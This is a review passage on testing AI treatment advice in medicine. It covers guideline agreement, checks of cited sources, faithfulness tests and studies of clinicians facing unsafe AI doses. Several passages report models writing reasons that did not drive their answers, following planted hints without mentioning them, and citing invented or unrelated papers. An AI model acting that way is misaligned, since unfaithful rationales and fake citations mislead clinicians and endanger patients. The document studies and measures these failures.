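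Repeating a question can also expose a weak rationale. GPT-3.5 recommended surgery for a 72-year-old woman, citing her lack of other significant illnesses. Given the identical prompt again, it cited the same reason for recommending the catheter procedure. A reason that supports both treatments equally well is unlikely to explain why the model chose either one.

### Agreement and survival in liver cancer

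In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how long patients lived, using a Korean registry of 13,614 people diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025, they gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each patient's data and the guidelines from the time of diagnosis, and asked for the single best treatment.

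The models' choices matched the treatment patients had received in 31.1%, 32.7% and 26.8% of cases, respectively. The researchers then compared survival between patients whose treatment matched the model's choice and those whose treatment did not. A hazard ratio below 1 means matched patients died at a lower rate.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
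| B (intermediate) | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| C (advanced) | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.48 |

The matched and unmatched patients were different to begin with, so comparing them does not show that doctors should follow the model in early disease and ignore it in advanced disease. In stage A, GPT-4o often recommended surgery for patients whose doctors had used less demanding treatments, such as chemoembolisation, which delivers chemotherapy to the tumour and blocks its blood supply. These unmatched patients were older and had weaker livers. In stage C, the matched patients were sicker. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of them, compared with 24% of the unmatched patients.

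The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured. But the registry did not record where in the liver the tumour was or whether a surgeon could remove it, and both affect the choice of treatment and survival. Among patients who received the same treatment, those whose treatment matched the model's advice did not consistently live longer. Yang and colleagues attribute the results to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the models' advice.

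The match rate does not measure adherence to the guideline either, because it compares the model's choices with the doctors'. In stage C, some doctors treated the liver tumour directly although the guideline recommended drugs that act on the whole body. If the model followed the guideline for those patients, its choice would count as a mismatch. Other mismatches may be the model's mistakes, but the study did not separately check the model's choices against the guideline.

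A smaller study got a very different result for the same disease. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* compared models with one hospital's tumour board in 50 patients with this type of liver cancer and 50 with cancers of the bile ducts or gallbladder. It found "substantial" agreement, though the level varied markedly between models. Agreement seems to depend as much on the patients, the information supplied and the doctors used for comparison as on the model.

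### Scoring departures

None of these tests can distinguish a justified departure from ignorance of the guideline. CPGBench gives 0 for a missing recommendation whatever the reason, and MedGUIDE gives no credit for a good argument against the listed answer. These scores may even favour novices, since *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* notes that experienced clinicians deviate from guidelines more often.

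A better scoring rule could use pairs of cases that differ only in the fact that justifies an exception, and give a point only when the model gets both cases right. In the earlier example of a protocol that requires 30 mL/kg of fluid for everyone, the pair would be two patients in septic shock, one with severe heart failure and one without. Experts agree that the patient with heart failure should get less. A model that always follows the protocol would get only one case right in each pair, as would a model that always recommends less, so both would score zero.

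Testers could also prompt the model for advice twice, once without the guideline text and once with it, and require the output to include the recommendation it departs from.

| Without the text | With the text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Departs | Follows | Did not know the recommendation, or deferred to the text |
| Departs | Departs, with the recommendation and patient facts correct | Possibly justified |
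| Departs | Departs, with the recommendation or a patient fact wrong | Error in applying the guideline |
| Follows | Departs | Misread the text, or retrieved the wrong passage |

GPT-4.1's answer on Ewing sarcoma belongs in the first row. Researchers could distinguish ignorance from deference by giving the model a version of the guideline with an obviously harmful change. If the model follows that version too, its agreement with the real guideline is weak evidence of good judgement.

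Evaluations also need to score unnecessary departures from guidelines separately from missed exceptions. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, tested models on a dental guideline and found that models with high overall accuracy could still differ in their tendencies towards false positives and false negatives. Asking a model to answer as a professional changed its pattern of errors, sometimes for the worse.

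Testing whether models make justified exceptions to guidelines would require cases that include the reasons for those exceptions, such as a patient's refusal of surgery. *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning* found that DeepSeek and ChatGPT outperformed oncologists, but the models received only clinical and pathology data, with nothing about drug access, insurance or patients' preferences. According to the paper, the models' better scores reflect agreement with guidelines rather than what would be feasible.

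Each real case would need two reference answers: the treatment the guideline advises and the treatment the clinicians chose, with their reason for any difference. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) provides the first for 121 patients with lung cancer, whose cases oncologists labelled with the matching NCCN path. Adding the second would take more work, and experts would not always agree on which exceptions were justified. Even then, the scoring rule could credit only exceptions that experts already accept, and could not show whether another treatment works better than the guideline's.

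## Whether a language model's reasons and citations can be checked

An 82-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. He weighs 75 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, which suggests poor kidney function. A language model recommends the reduced dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Its rationale is that his impaired kidney function and his age together meet the criteria on the drug's label.

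Under the US label, the full dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day. Patients get half that dose if they meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This man meets two, so the advice follows the label and the rationale describes the label correctly. But the stated reason may not be the real one, as with the albumin that software recommended because of the patient's ward. The model may recommend the reduced dose for everyone over 80. Rerunning it with a different creatinine could reveal this.

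### How a model produces a rationale

A language model generates text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it, so it matters whether the reasons come before or after the advice.

If a model writes its reasoning before its advice (often called a chain of thought), the reasoning can influence the advice. But the patient's details are still in the prompt, so the model may recommend a reduced dose because he is 82, regardless of what it wrote about his kidneys. Some products also show users only a summary of the reasoning.

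If a language model gives its advice before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have produced the advice. They may still happen to describe what did, but the model is generating text that fits advice it has already written.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that answers can contain false statements even with retrieval. When a statement is true, the model may have produced it from its training and attached a retrieved source as the citation. A reader can use the citation to check the claim, but not to determine where the model got it.

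Xu, Gao and colleagues (*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, 2026) tested whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer affects that answer. They gave 14 models medical exam questions, then damaged the models' reasoning by cutting it in half, deleting a step or replacing a key word, and had the models continue from there. In 11 of the 14, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the models also answered without written reasoning and typically did about as well.

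The models could still see the question, so they could have solved it again from scratch. Most were also small, and a leading model may depend more on its reasoning in a difficult case. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. Such reasoning may still be true and may help a reader find a mistake.

### Checking the sources

A rationale can mix sound and unsound claims, so a test of source support takes them one at a time:

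1. Split the rationale into separate factual claims. Check the claims about the patient against the record.
2. Find each cited document, and confirm that it exists and is the current edition.
3. Open the cited passage and read the text around it.
4. Judge whether the passage fully supports the claim, partly supports it, does not support it or contradicts it.

Suppose the model had instead written in its rationale that, under the label, the dose is halved whenever creatinine reaches 1.5. The passage partly supports this because the threshold is right, but the patient must also meet a second criterion. A hurried reader who finds "1.5" in the text could easily miss the error.

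*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the intended use. Apixaban's label also gives 2.5 mg twice a day as the usual dose after a hip replacement. That passage supports the claim that 2.5 mg is an approved dose but does not apply to a man with atrial fibrillation.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, software that runs this kind of test on a large scale. The study examined seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one. Doctors' independent assessments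 supported the results.

More recent models do better when they are given the guideline text. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions based on sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models received these sections and had to follow every clinical claim with an exact quote. Software checked that the quote was in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model that did not see the rest of the guideline then judged whether the quote supported the whole claim.

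| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Fully supported by that quote | Fully supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

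In most of Claude Opus 5's failures, the quote supported only part of the claim, and the sections the model had read usually contained the rest. Its score of 37.1% therefore doesn't mean that nearly two thirds of its claims were false. But a clinician would still have to open the guideline to confirm the partly supported claims, which the quotes were meant to make unnecessary. The last column counts claims without an exact quote as failures, so its two lowest scores reflect poor quoting as much as poor content.

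These conditions were favourable because Zhang and colleagues generated every question from guideline text that contained an answer. A rationale for a departure often depends on a claim that isn't in the guideline, such as that a certain kind of patient does better on another drug. The model then has to find another source.

### Invented, misquoted and outdated sources

Models that work from memory are bad at naming their sources, as CPGBench showed for guidelines. Asking for references may produce more of them without making them useful. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, asked models about 36 cases of rare nerve and muscle diseases. They told three of the models to support every claim with a paper's number in PubMed, a database of medical papers.

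| Model | Numbers cited | Paper in the right field | Real but unrelated paper | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

Someone who checked only whether each paper exists would accept 94% of the Opus citations. Even the 15.3% counted as relevant were judged leniently, because any paper about neuromuscular disease qualified, whether or not it supported the claim. But the models could not look anything up, and the long ID numbers of papers on rare diseases are especially hard to recall. A product that searches PubMed should do much better.

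Ahmed and colleagues also found that language models asked to judge the citations accepted invented ones, because they had no database to check. A reference may also be fake even if another article cites it. *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (Eye on Optics, 2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 published papers. Those papers were about one in 900 of the papers screened, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023.

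A model can also misquote a real guideline. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* describes the concern that a model will turn a weak recommendation into definite advice. For example, "the guideline recommends steroids in septic shock" overstates a conditional suggestion based on low-certainty evidence. A checker who looked only for the drug's name in the guideline would miss this. The overstatement also makes a departure from the suggestion look more serious than it is.

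Reported rates of support also depend on how strictly the checker grades. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that links claims to PubMed papers, and report 99% "claim-support agreement" in a check of 200 claims. This measure counts every claim that the cited abstract did not contradict. The abstract directly supported 53% of the claims, and another 46% were on the same topic but went beyond what it stated. The 53% figure is more useful to a clinician deciding whether to depart from a guideline.

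Guidelines sometimes misreport their sources. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small language model to screen citations in 6,152 guideline articles, and reviewers confirmed 32 cases in which the cited article contradicted the guideline's statement. More than half of these concerned how well a treatment works. Because the cases came from a screening exercise, they do not give an error rate. A model's rationale could quote such a guideline perfectly and still repeat a false claim about a trial.

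Outdated guidelines are easier to deal with. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 in 2024, a few days after the World Health Organization updated its hepatitis B guideline. The researchers wrote five cases in which the old and new editions gave different advice. GPT-4's recommendations were 51% consistent with the new edition without the text and 91% with it. Retrieval can also reduce false statements. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, which used a German guideline on oral surgery, the rate fell from 42% to 4%, though the scoring was automated.

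Retrieval helps only if someone keeps the collection up to date. *SentryLine* (2026), a system for cancer care, flags a claim as outdated only when it can quote a newer passage that replaces it. This prevents the model from inventing a change in the guideline. But if nobody has added the new edition to the collection, the system has no newer passage to quote and gives no warning.

### Changing a patient fact

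None of these checks can show whether the man's creatinine affected the advice on apixaban. A tester can find out by lowering it from 1.6 to 1.0, leaving everything else unchanged and running the model again. The man now meets only the age criterion, so the labelled dose is the full dose.

| New advice | New rationale | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | Cites the normal creatinine | Creatinine was decisive, as stated |
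| Full dose | Does not mention creatinine | Creatinine was decisive, but the new rationale leaves it out |
| Reduced dose | Still cites poor kidney function | Creatinine was not decisive, and the rationale misstates the new result |
| Reduced dose | Cites only his age | Creatinine was not decisive, and the model has produced another reason |

The tester should run each version several times, because answers can vary. If the advice doesn't change, creatinine may still have favoured the reduced dose without being necessary for it. To help explain the result, the tester can restore the creatinine to 1.6 and lower the age to 78, which again makes the full dose the labelled one. A model that changes its advice when the age changes but not when the creatinine does is probably relying on age alone.

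The test works here because both criteria the man meets are necessary. If he weighed 58 kg, he would meet all three, and the reduced dose would still be right with a creatinine of 1.0, so unchanged advice would reveal little about the model. Sonna and Grastien look for the smallest sets of facts that justify a decision. At 75 kg, the only such set for the reduced dose is age and creatinine together, while at 58 kg any two of the three criteria are enough.

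### Adding a misleading hint

Another test keeps the patient's details the same and adds something to the prompt that should not determine the answer. If the advice changes, a faithful rationale would mention what was added. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Iván Arcuschin and colleagues later found after-the-fact justifications on ordinary prompts too, at rates that varied widely between models.

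In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used a blunter hint on 100 medical exam questions, a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint 51% of the time, while the other two models' almost never did. The researchers searched for mentions automatically and may have missed subtle ones.

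An explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint the model followed. Following the hint is not in itself unfaithful, since a model may treat a user's statement as information. Suppose the man's record contains an old note to "give 2.5 mg", and the model copies that dose but cites his kidneys as the reason. Its advice would look to the clinician like a second opinion but would only repeat the note. Claude's more frequent disclosure did not make it better at resisting the hints, but it would let a reader discount the advice.

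Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of the 2023 test in which the correct answer to every sample question was B. This had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. A model's resistance to one kind of misleading cue is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

### Results from removing or editing facts

Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then blanked out the quotes one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions and reported that 23.3% of the cited medical concepts were necessary for the answer.

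These low figures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that uses all of them can still answer correctly when one is removed. This may also be why Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%). They suggest instead that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them later. Their study also has some inconsistencies: the scores for individual models average about 25% rather than 23.3%, and some of the "removed" concepts in the worked example do not appear in the case as printed.

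Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models when facts were removed, so Afolabi and colleagues' claim that removing facts helped more often than it hurt is misleading too. For ChatGPT-5, they compared how often answers improved on the 8 questions the model first got wrong with how often they got worse on the 92 it first got right.

Xu and colleagues edited facts instead of deleting them. They changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", for example, or swapped "mild" and "severe", or changed the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. The results for 11 models with openly available weights were:

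| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, but two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that keeping the original answer was defensible in 98.5% of them. Some of the edited facts may therefore not have been worth mentioning. The 16.6% is more worrying, because in those cases the edit changed the answer and the reasoning gave no sign of it. The clinicians rated 75 of these changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one, a patient who appeared to have sepsis was no longer treated as urgent after a change in age or sex.

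The apixaban test avoids much of this ambiguity because the tester changes a fact that the rationale cites and knows that the correct dose changes with it. None of these three studies was designed that way, and all of them used multiple-choice questions, whereas clinicians usually get advice as free text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* lists a free-text version of Afolabi and colleagues' test as still missing. Until someone builds one, the published rates are a poor guide to how often a particular hospital's system gives false reasons.

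### When the two tests disagree

A rationale can pass the guideline check and fail the faithfulness test because the guideline check compares it only with the label and the patient's record. If the model actually halves the dose for everyone over 80, the guideline check would reveal the mistake only when the model recommended a dose too low to protect an 82-year-old with healthy kidneys against a stroke.

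In the reverse case, a model states its real reason, but that reason is wrong. Suppose it halves the dose whenever creatinine is above 1.2 and says the label requires this. Lowering the creatinine from 1.6 to 1.0 changes the advice for the reason the model gives. But the label has no such rule, and a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.3 would get half the dose he needs. This error is easier to catch because anyone can check the stated threshold against the label.

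A model can also faithfully follow a bad source. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), researchers replaced the treatment in medical questions and the accompanying evidence with something else, sometimes a toxic substance. Models given the altered evidence answered much as they had with the original. In some of the toxic cases, they gave definite answers with plausible explanations. The supplied text would fully support such an answer, so a checker has to open the original publication.

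A clinician can run the apixaban test in a minute or two if the software allows edits to the patient's data. Many tools take the data straight from the hospital record, so only the developer or the hospital's technical staff can run the test. They can also test hundreds of patients on either side of each threshold, which would show whether the model regularly ignores creatinine or did so only once.

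## What clinicians do with AI treatment advice and its explanation

A doctor on a ward round sees a recommended drug or dose, perhaps with a chart, a score or a line of fixed text beside it, and decides whether to follow it. She will rarely edit the patient's data and rerun the software first. Several experiments have recorded what clinicians prescribe after seeing such advice, and some deliberately included wrong advice.

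Acceptance is the share of recommendations that clinicians follow. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Suppose clinicians follow 70% of a system's safe recommendations and 15% of its unsafe ones, and a new explanation raises these figures to 80% and 25%. Acceptance has risen, but so has the number of patients who get a dangerous dose. To test whether an explanation improves reliance, researchers have to include bad advice and also show the same advice without the explanation.

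### Choosing an antidepressant

For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues recruited 220 US clinicians online in August 2019, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read 17 short descriptions of patients with major depression who had already tried one drug without success, and chose an antidepressant for each patient.

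Five descriptions came without advice. With the other 12, the screen showed a list of five recommended drugs, highlighted the top one and gave its predicted chance of keeping the patient on treatment for three months. No real model produced the list. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). The researchers put a drug with the top score first in eight cases and a drug scored 0 first in the other four. For a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure, for example, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which is also a less preferred choice in published guidelines.

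The advice came alone or with one of three explanations. The first was a placebo, a line saying the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The second listed four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The third gave prescribing rules of thumb written by two experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. With advice, the averages were:

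| Explanation | Good advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo line | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four items from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299 across all the versions. Good advice raised it to 0.384, but that gain could easily be due to chance. Overall, clinicians with advice scored 0.356, almost the same as without it. This overall score depends on the study's design, since a third of the advice was wrong, and most developers would hope for a lower error rate. But even a tool that was always right would have helped little in this study, because clinicians mostly didn't take the advice. Choosing the tool's top recommendation every time would have scored 0.667.

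The list of four items scored lowest with wrong advice, and it was the only version that scored significantly below the no-advice baseline. But its score (0.262) was not significantly different from that of wrong advice alone (0.298), so the result does not show that such explanations make bad advice more dangerous, although people often cite it as evidence that they do. The study does give reason to doubt that a list of patient facts helps clinicians catch a mistake. The rules of thumb scored highest with wrong advice, perhaps because a stated contraindication gives the reader something to check against the patient, though that difference may also be due to chance.

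Clinicians' confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice, so they could not use it to tell that the advice was wrong. Familiarity with machine learning didn't help either. Clinicians who called themselves "extremely familiar" with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those "not at all familiar", but more familiar clinicians tended to score lower. Those who ignored nearly all the advice avoided good recommendations as well as bad ones.

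The patients were hypothetical, and the researchers reused five descriptions under new names. They also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust the system, as they might over months of use. The baseline of 0.357 means that practising psychiatrists often disagreed with the expert panel even without AI advice. Some of the "errors" may be ordinary differences of opinion, because several drugs are often reasonable choices in psychiatry.

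### Doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested 86 intensive care doctors using real recommendations from the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy trained on Boston hospital records. The doctors worked through 16 cases on a computer, four of them for practice, and set the dose of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. There was no answer key for these doses.

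Each case came in one of four versions. Doctors saw the patient's data alone, with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, with the AI's doses, or with the AI's doses and an explanation listing five measurements. Different doctors saw the same patient in different versions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

| Added to the patient's data | Average difference in fluid dose, mL/h | Average difference in vasopressor dose, µg/kg/min |
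|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences are measured against the doses chosen by doctors who saw only the data. They were statistically significant for both AI versions but not when doctors saw other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation had no substantial effect and didn't significantly change how long doctors spent on a case (83 seconds with it, 79 without).

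The figures include changes in either direction, so they measure whether the advice affected prescriptions, not whether it improved them. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the AI's doses differed from what the Boston doctors had given. Nobody knows which dose was better for those patients, and clinicians face the same uncertainty when an AI recommendation departs from guidelines in practice.

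Prescriptions also varied more from doctor to doctor when the recommended dose was higher than the doctors' usual one, and less when it was lower. Buying such a tool therefore might not make a hospital's care more uniform.

One reason the explanation had so little effect may be that it didn't justify the recommended dose. The AI Clinician gives the same advice to everyone in a group of similar patients. The explanation listed the five measurements on which this patient came closest to the group's average, which gave a reason for putting the patient in the group but not for giving that group that dose. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the dose alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, in which case an explanation could not have persuaded anyone else.

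### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The same team then ran an experiment with planted errors, using a simulation suite in London instead of a laptop. The suite had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Two papers report this experiment, so their results are not independent. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) covers the decisions of all 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers where 19 of them looked, because the tracking glasses did not work well enough for the rest.

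Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis. For each one, the doctor examined the mannequin and the records, prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, and then saw the AI's doses on a large screen. The doctor could then revise the prescription or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the software if it were about to give its doses automatically. This let doctors accept doses that they would not have chosen but did not consider dangerous.

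The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received six. Four were safe, always including the first, and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing. In one case the unsafe advice was to raise the vasopressor sharply in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. In a pilot test with other doctors, 93% of their judgements agreed with the safe and unsafe labels.

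Doctors changed their prescription after seeing the AI's advice in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%.

| | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose, mL/h | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose, µg/kg/min | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice, because it also counts doctors who did not stop the advice but asked for a second opinion. This assumes the colleague would have stopped it, which is likely but not certain, because doctors with at least five years' intensive care experience stopped unsafe advice in only 83% of their own trials. In roughly 13 of the 76 trials, the doctor would have let the unsafe dose through, and in about six of those the doctor didn't ask for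 a second opinion.

Doctors in the simulation also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a system made 100 recommendations and five were unsafe, doctors intervening at the simulation's rates would stop about four of the unsafe ones and about 28 of the 95 safe ones. Most of their interventions would then block safe advice, some of which might have been better than their own. Real rates could be higher or lower. A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and doctors who had just seen one absurd dose may have become more suspicious of the next.

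Stopping the advice did not necessarily mean being unaffected by it. The researchers measured influence as

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans 0.20 µg/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.30, the influence is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 0.25. This doctor might well refuse to let the software give 0.60 but has still raised the patient's dose by half because of it. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring if the hospital can provide one at night.

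In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had been about to stop. Two people are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the result is a reminder that colleagues can add to the pressure to follow AI advice.

#### Where the doctors looked

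The screen showed four explanations at once. One described in words how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives. The others were the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three past patients who had most influenced the model.

Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 gaze fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect such a difference, so doctors may still look more at the explanation when the dose seems wrong. The doctors also did not look back significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out why the advice was odd.

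This experiment could not test whether doctors reject unsafe advice because they notice a flaw in its explanation, which is how explanations are supposed to protect patients. The explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a close reading could not have revealed an unsafe dose. No group saw the advice without explanations, either. The doctors' success in stopping unsafe doses is therefore better evidence for their own clinical judgement than against explanations in general.

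The doctors could use that judgement more easily because they had settled on a dose before seeing the AI's. If a product shows its recommendation as soon as the doctor opens the record, the doctor has no earlier decision to compare it with. The doctors in the study were also under no time pressure, and the planted errors were deliberately extreme, so doctors would probably miss smaller but still harmful errors more often.

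The definition of "unsafe" also makes the experiment harder to apply to departures from guidelines. The researchers based it on doses that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and they concede that an unusual dose may be right for a particular patient. A doctor who stopped every surprising recommendation would have done very well in this experiment, but would also stop every departure that was an improvement. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system may recommend actions that are better on average and occasionally worse, without giving users the context to tell which is which.

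### AI advice beside guideline advice

In the 2025 UK trial *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals decided whether each of 12 patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. For some patients, they had the clinical data and the UKHSA's decision aid. For the others, they also had two recommendations on the same screen, one from an AI model and one from a tool that applied a guideline. Optional pages explained each recommendation.

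Most decisions were similar with and without the extra advice. The clearest change came in a case where the AI and the guideline tool both recommended staying on intravenous treatment, as the patient's real doctors had done. Most clinicians without the tools chose to switch, while most with the tools did not. Where the trial found a statistical difference, the odds of switching with the tools were about an eighth of the odds without them (odds ratio 0.13). The interval ran from 0.03 to 0.50, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

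Because the two recommendations appeared together, their separate effects are unknown. A model trained on hospital records learns partly from doctors who were themselves following guidelines, so agreement between the two systems is less independent than it looks.

The trial also included cases in which the AI's recommendation was wrong, and clinicians often kept to their own decision in these cases. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account from CAMO-Net, the research network that ran the trial, presents this as a challenge to worries about automation bias. The result is encouraging, but these clinicians could see the national criteria, a third of them specialised in infectious diseases, and all had volunteered for a study of AI advice. If the guideline tool contradicted the AI in such a case, the contradiction itself may have alerted them. Such a warning takes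 little effort to provide and works without anyone understanding the model, but it would also discourage clinicians from following a justified departure from the guidelines, which would trigger the same warning.

Clinicians opened the AI's explanation only 9% of the time when it was available, and the guideline tool's even less often. Just over half opened an AI explanation at least once, so most knew what the explanations were like. Reading one took up about a quarter of the time spent on the case, which is a lot on a busy ward. Because clinicians opened so few explanations, the trial reveals little about their quality. In the simulation suite, the explanations were always on the screen. A comparison of the two settings suggests that studies with compulsory explanations overstate the role they would play in practice.

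A tool built to encourage switching from intravenous to oral antibiotics seems to have had its strongest influence when it advised against switching. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* reports that 19% of patients in England stay on intravenous antibiotics although they meet the criteria for switching. In *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making through fair interpretable machine*, an earlier paper from the same team, models using clinical measurements classified almost all patients as potentially suitable for oral treatment by the fourth day. Staying on the drip is the cautious choice for doctors, who are unlikely to be blamed for one more day of it, so they need less persuasion to wait than to switch. Waiting still carries a risk for the patient, because intravenous lines cause infections.

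### Explanations that raise acceptance

The explanation did not measurably increase the AI's influence in the 2023 dosing study, but a different kind of explanation may. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each patient, saw the software's advice and decided again. The advice came as the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart of feature attributions, or the result with both the chart and a clinical explanation.

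Clinicians accepted the advice more when it came with the clinical explanation than when they saw the result alone or with the chart. This may be because a clinical explanation uses the terms doctors use with one another, while with a bar chart they have to work out why a measurement matters. Those who accepted the advice more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

The study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the second decision was better than the first. The clinical explanation did some good if the advice was right but would have made matters worse if it was wrong, and a higher acceptance rate does not show which happened. The study suggests that its findings point to best practice for such systems, which is more than a result on acceptance can support.

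Other studies of clinicians' opinions are less consistent. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly change clinicians' trust, satisfaction or sense of understanding the recommendation. People with less expertise found the tool more helpful even without an explanation, and they may be the least able to recognise a bad recommendation. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked clinicians to rate how understandable and actionable three methods were. No pair of clinicians reached a kappa of 0.4, the study's threshold for moderate agreement, so there may be no single format that clinicians like best for developers to find.

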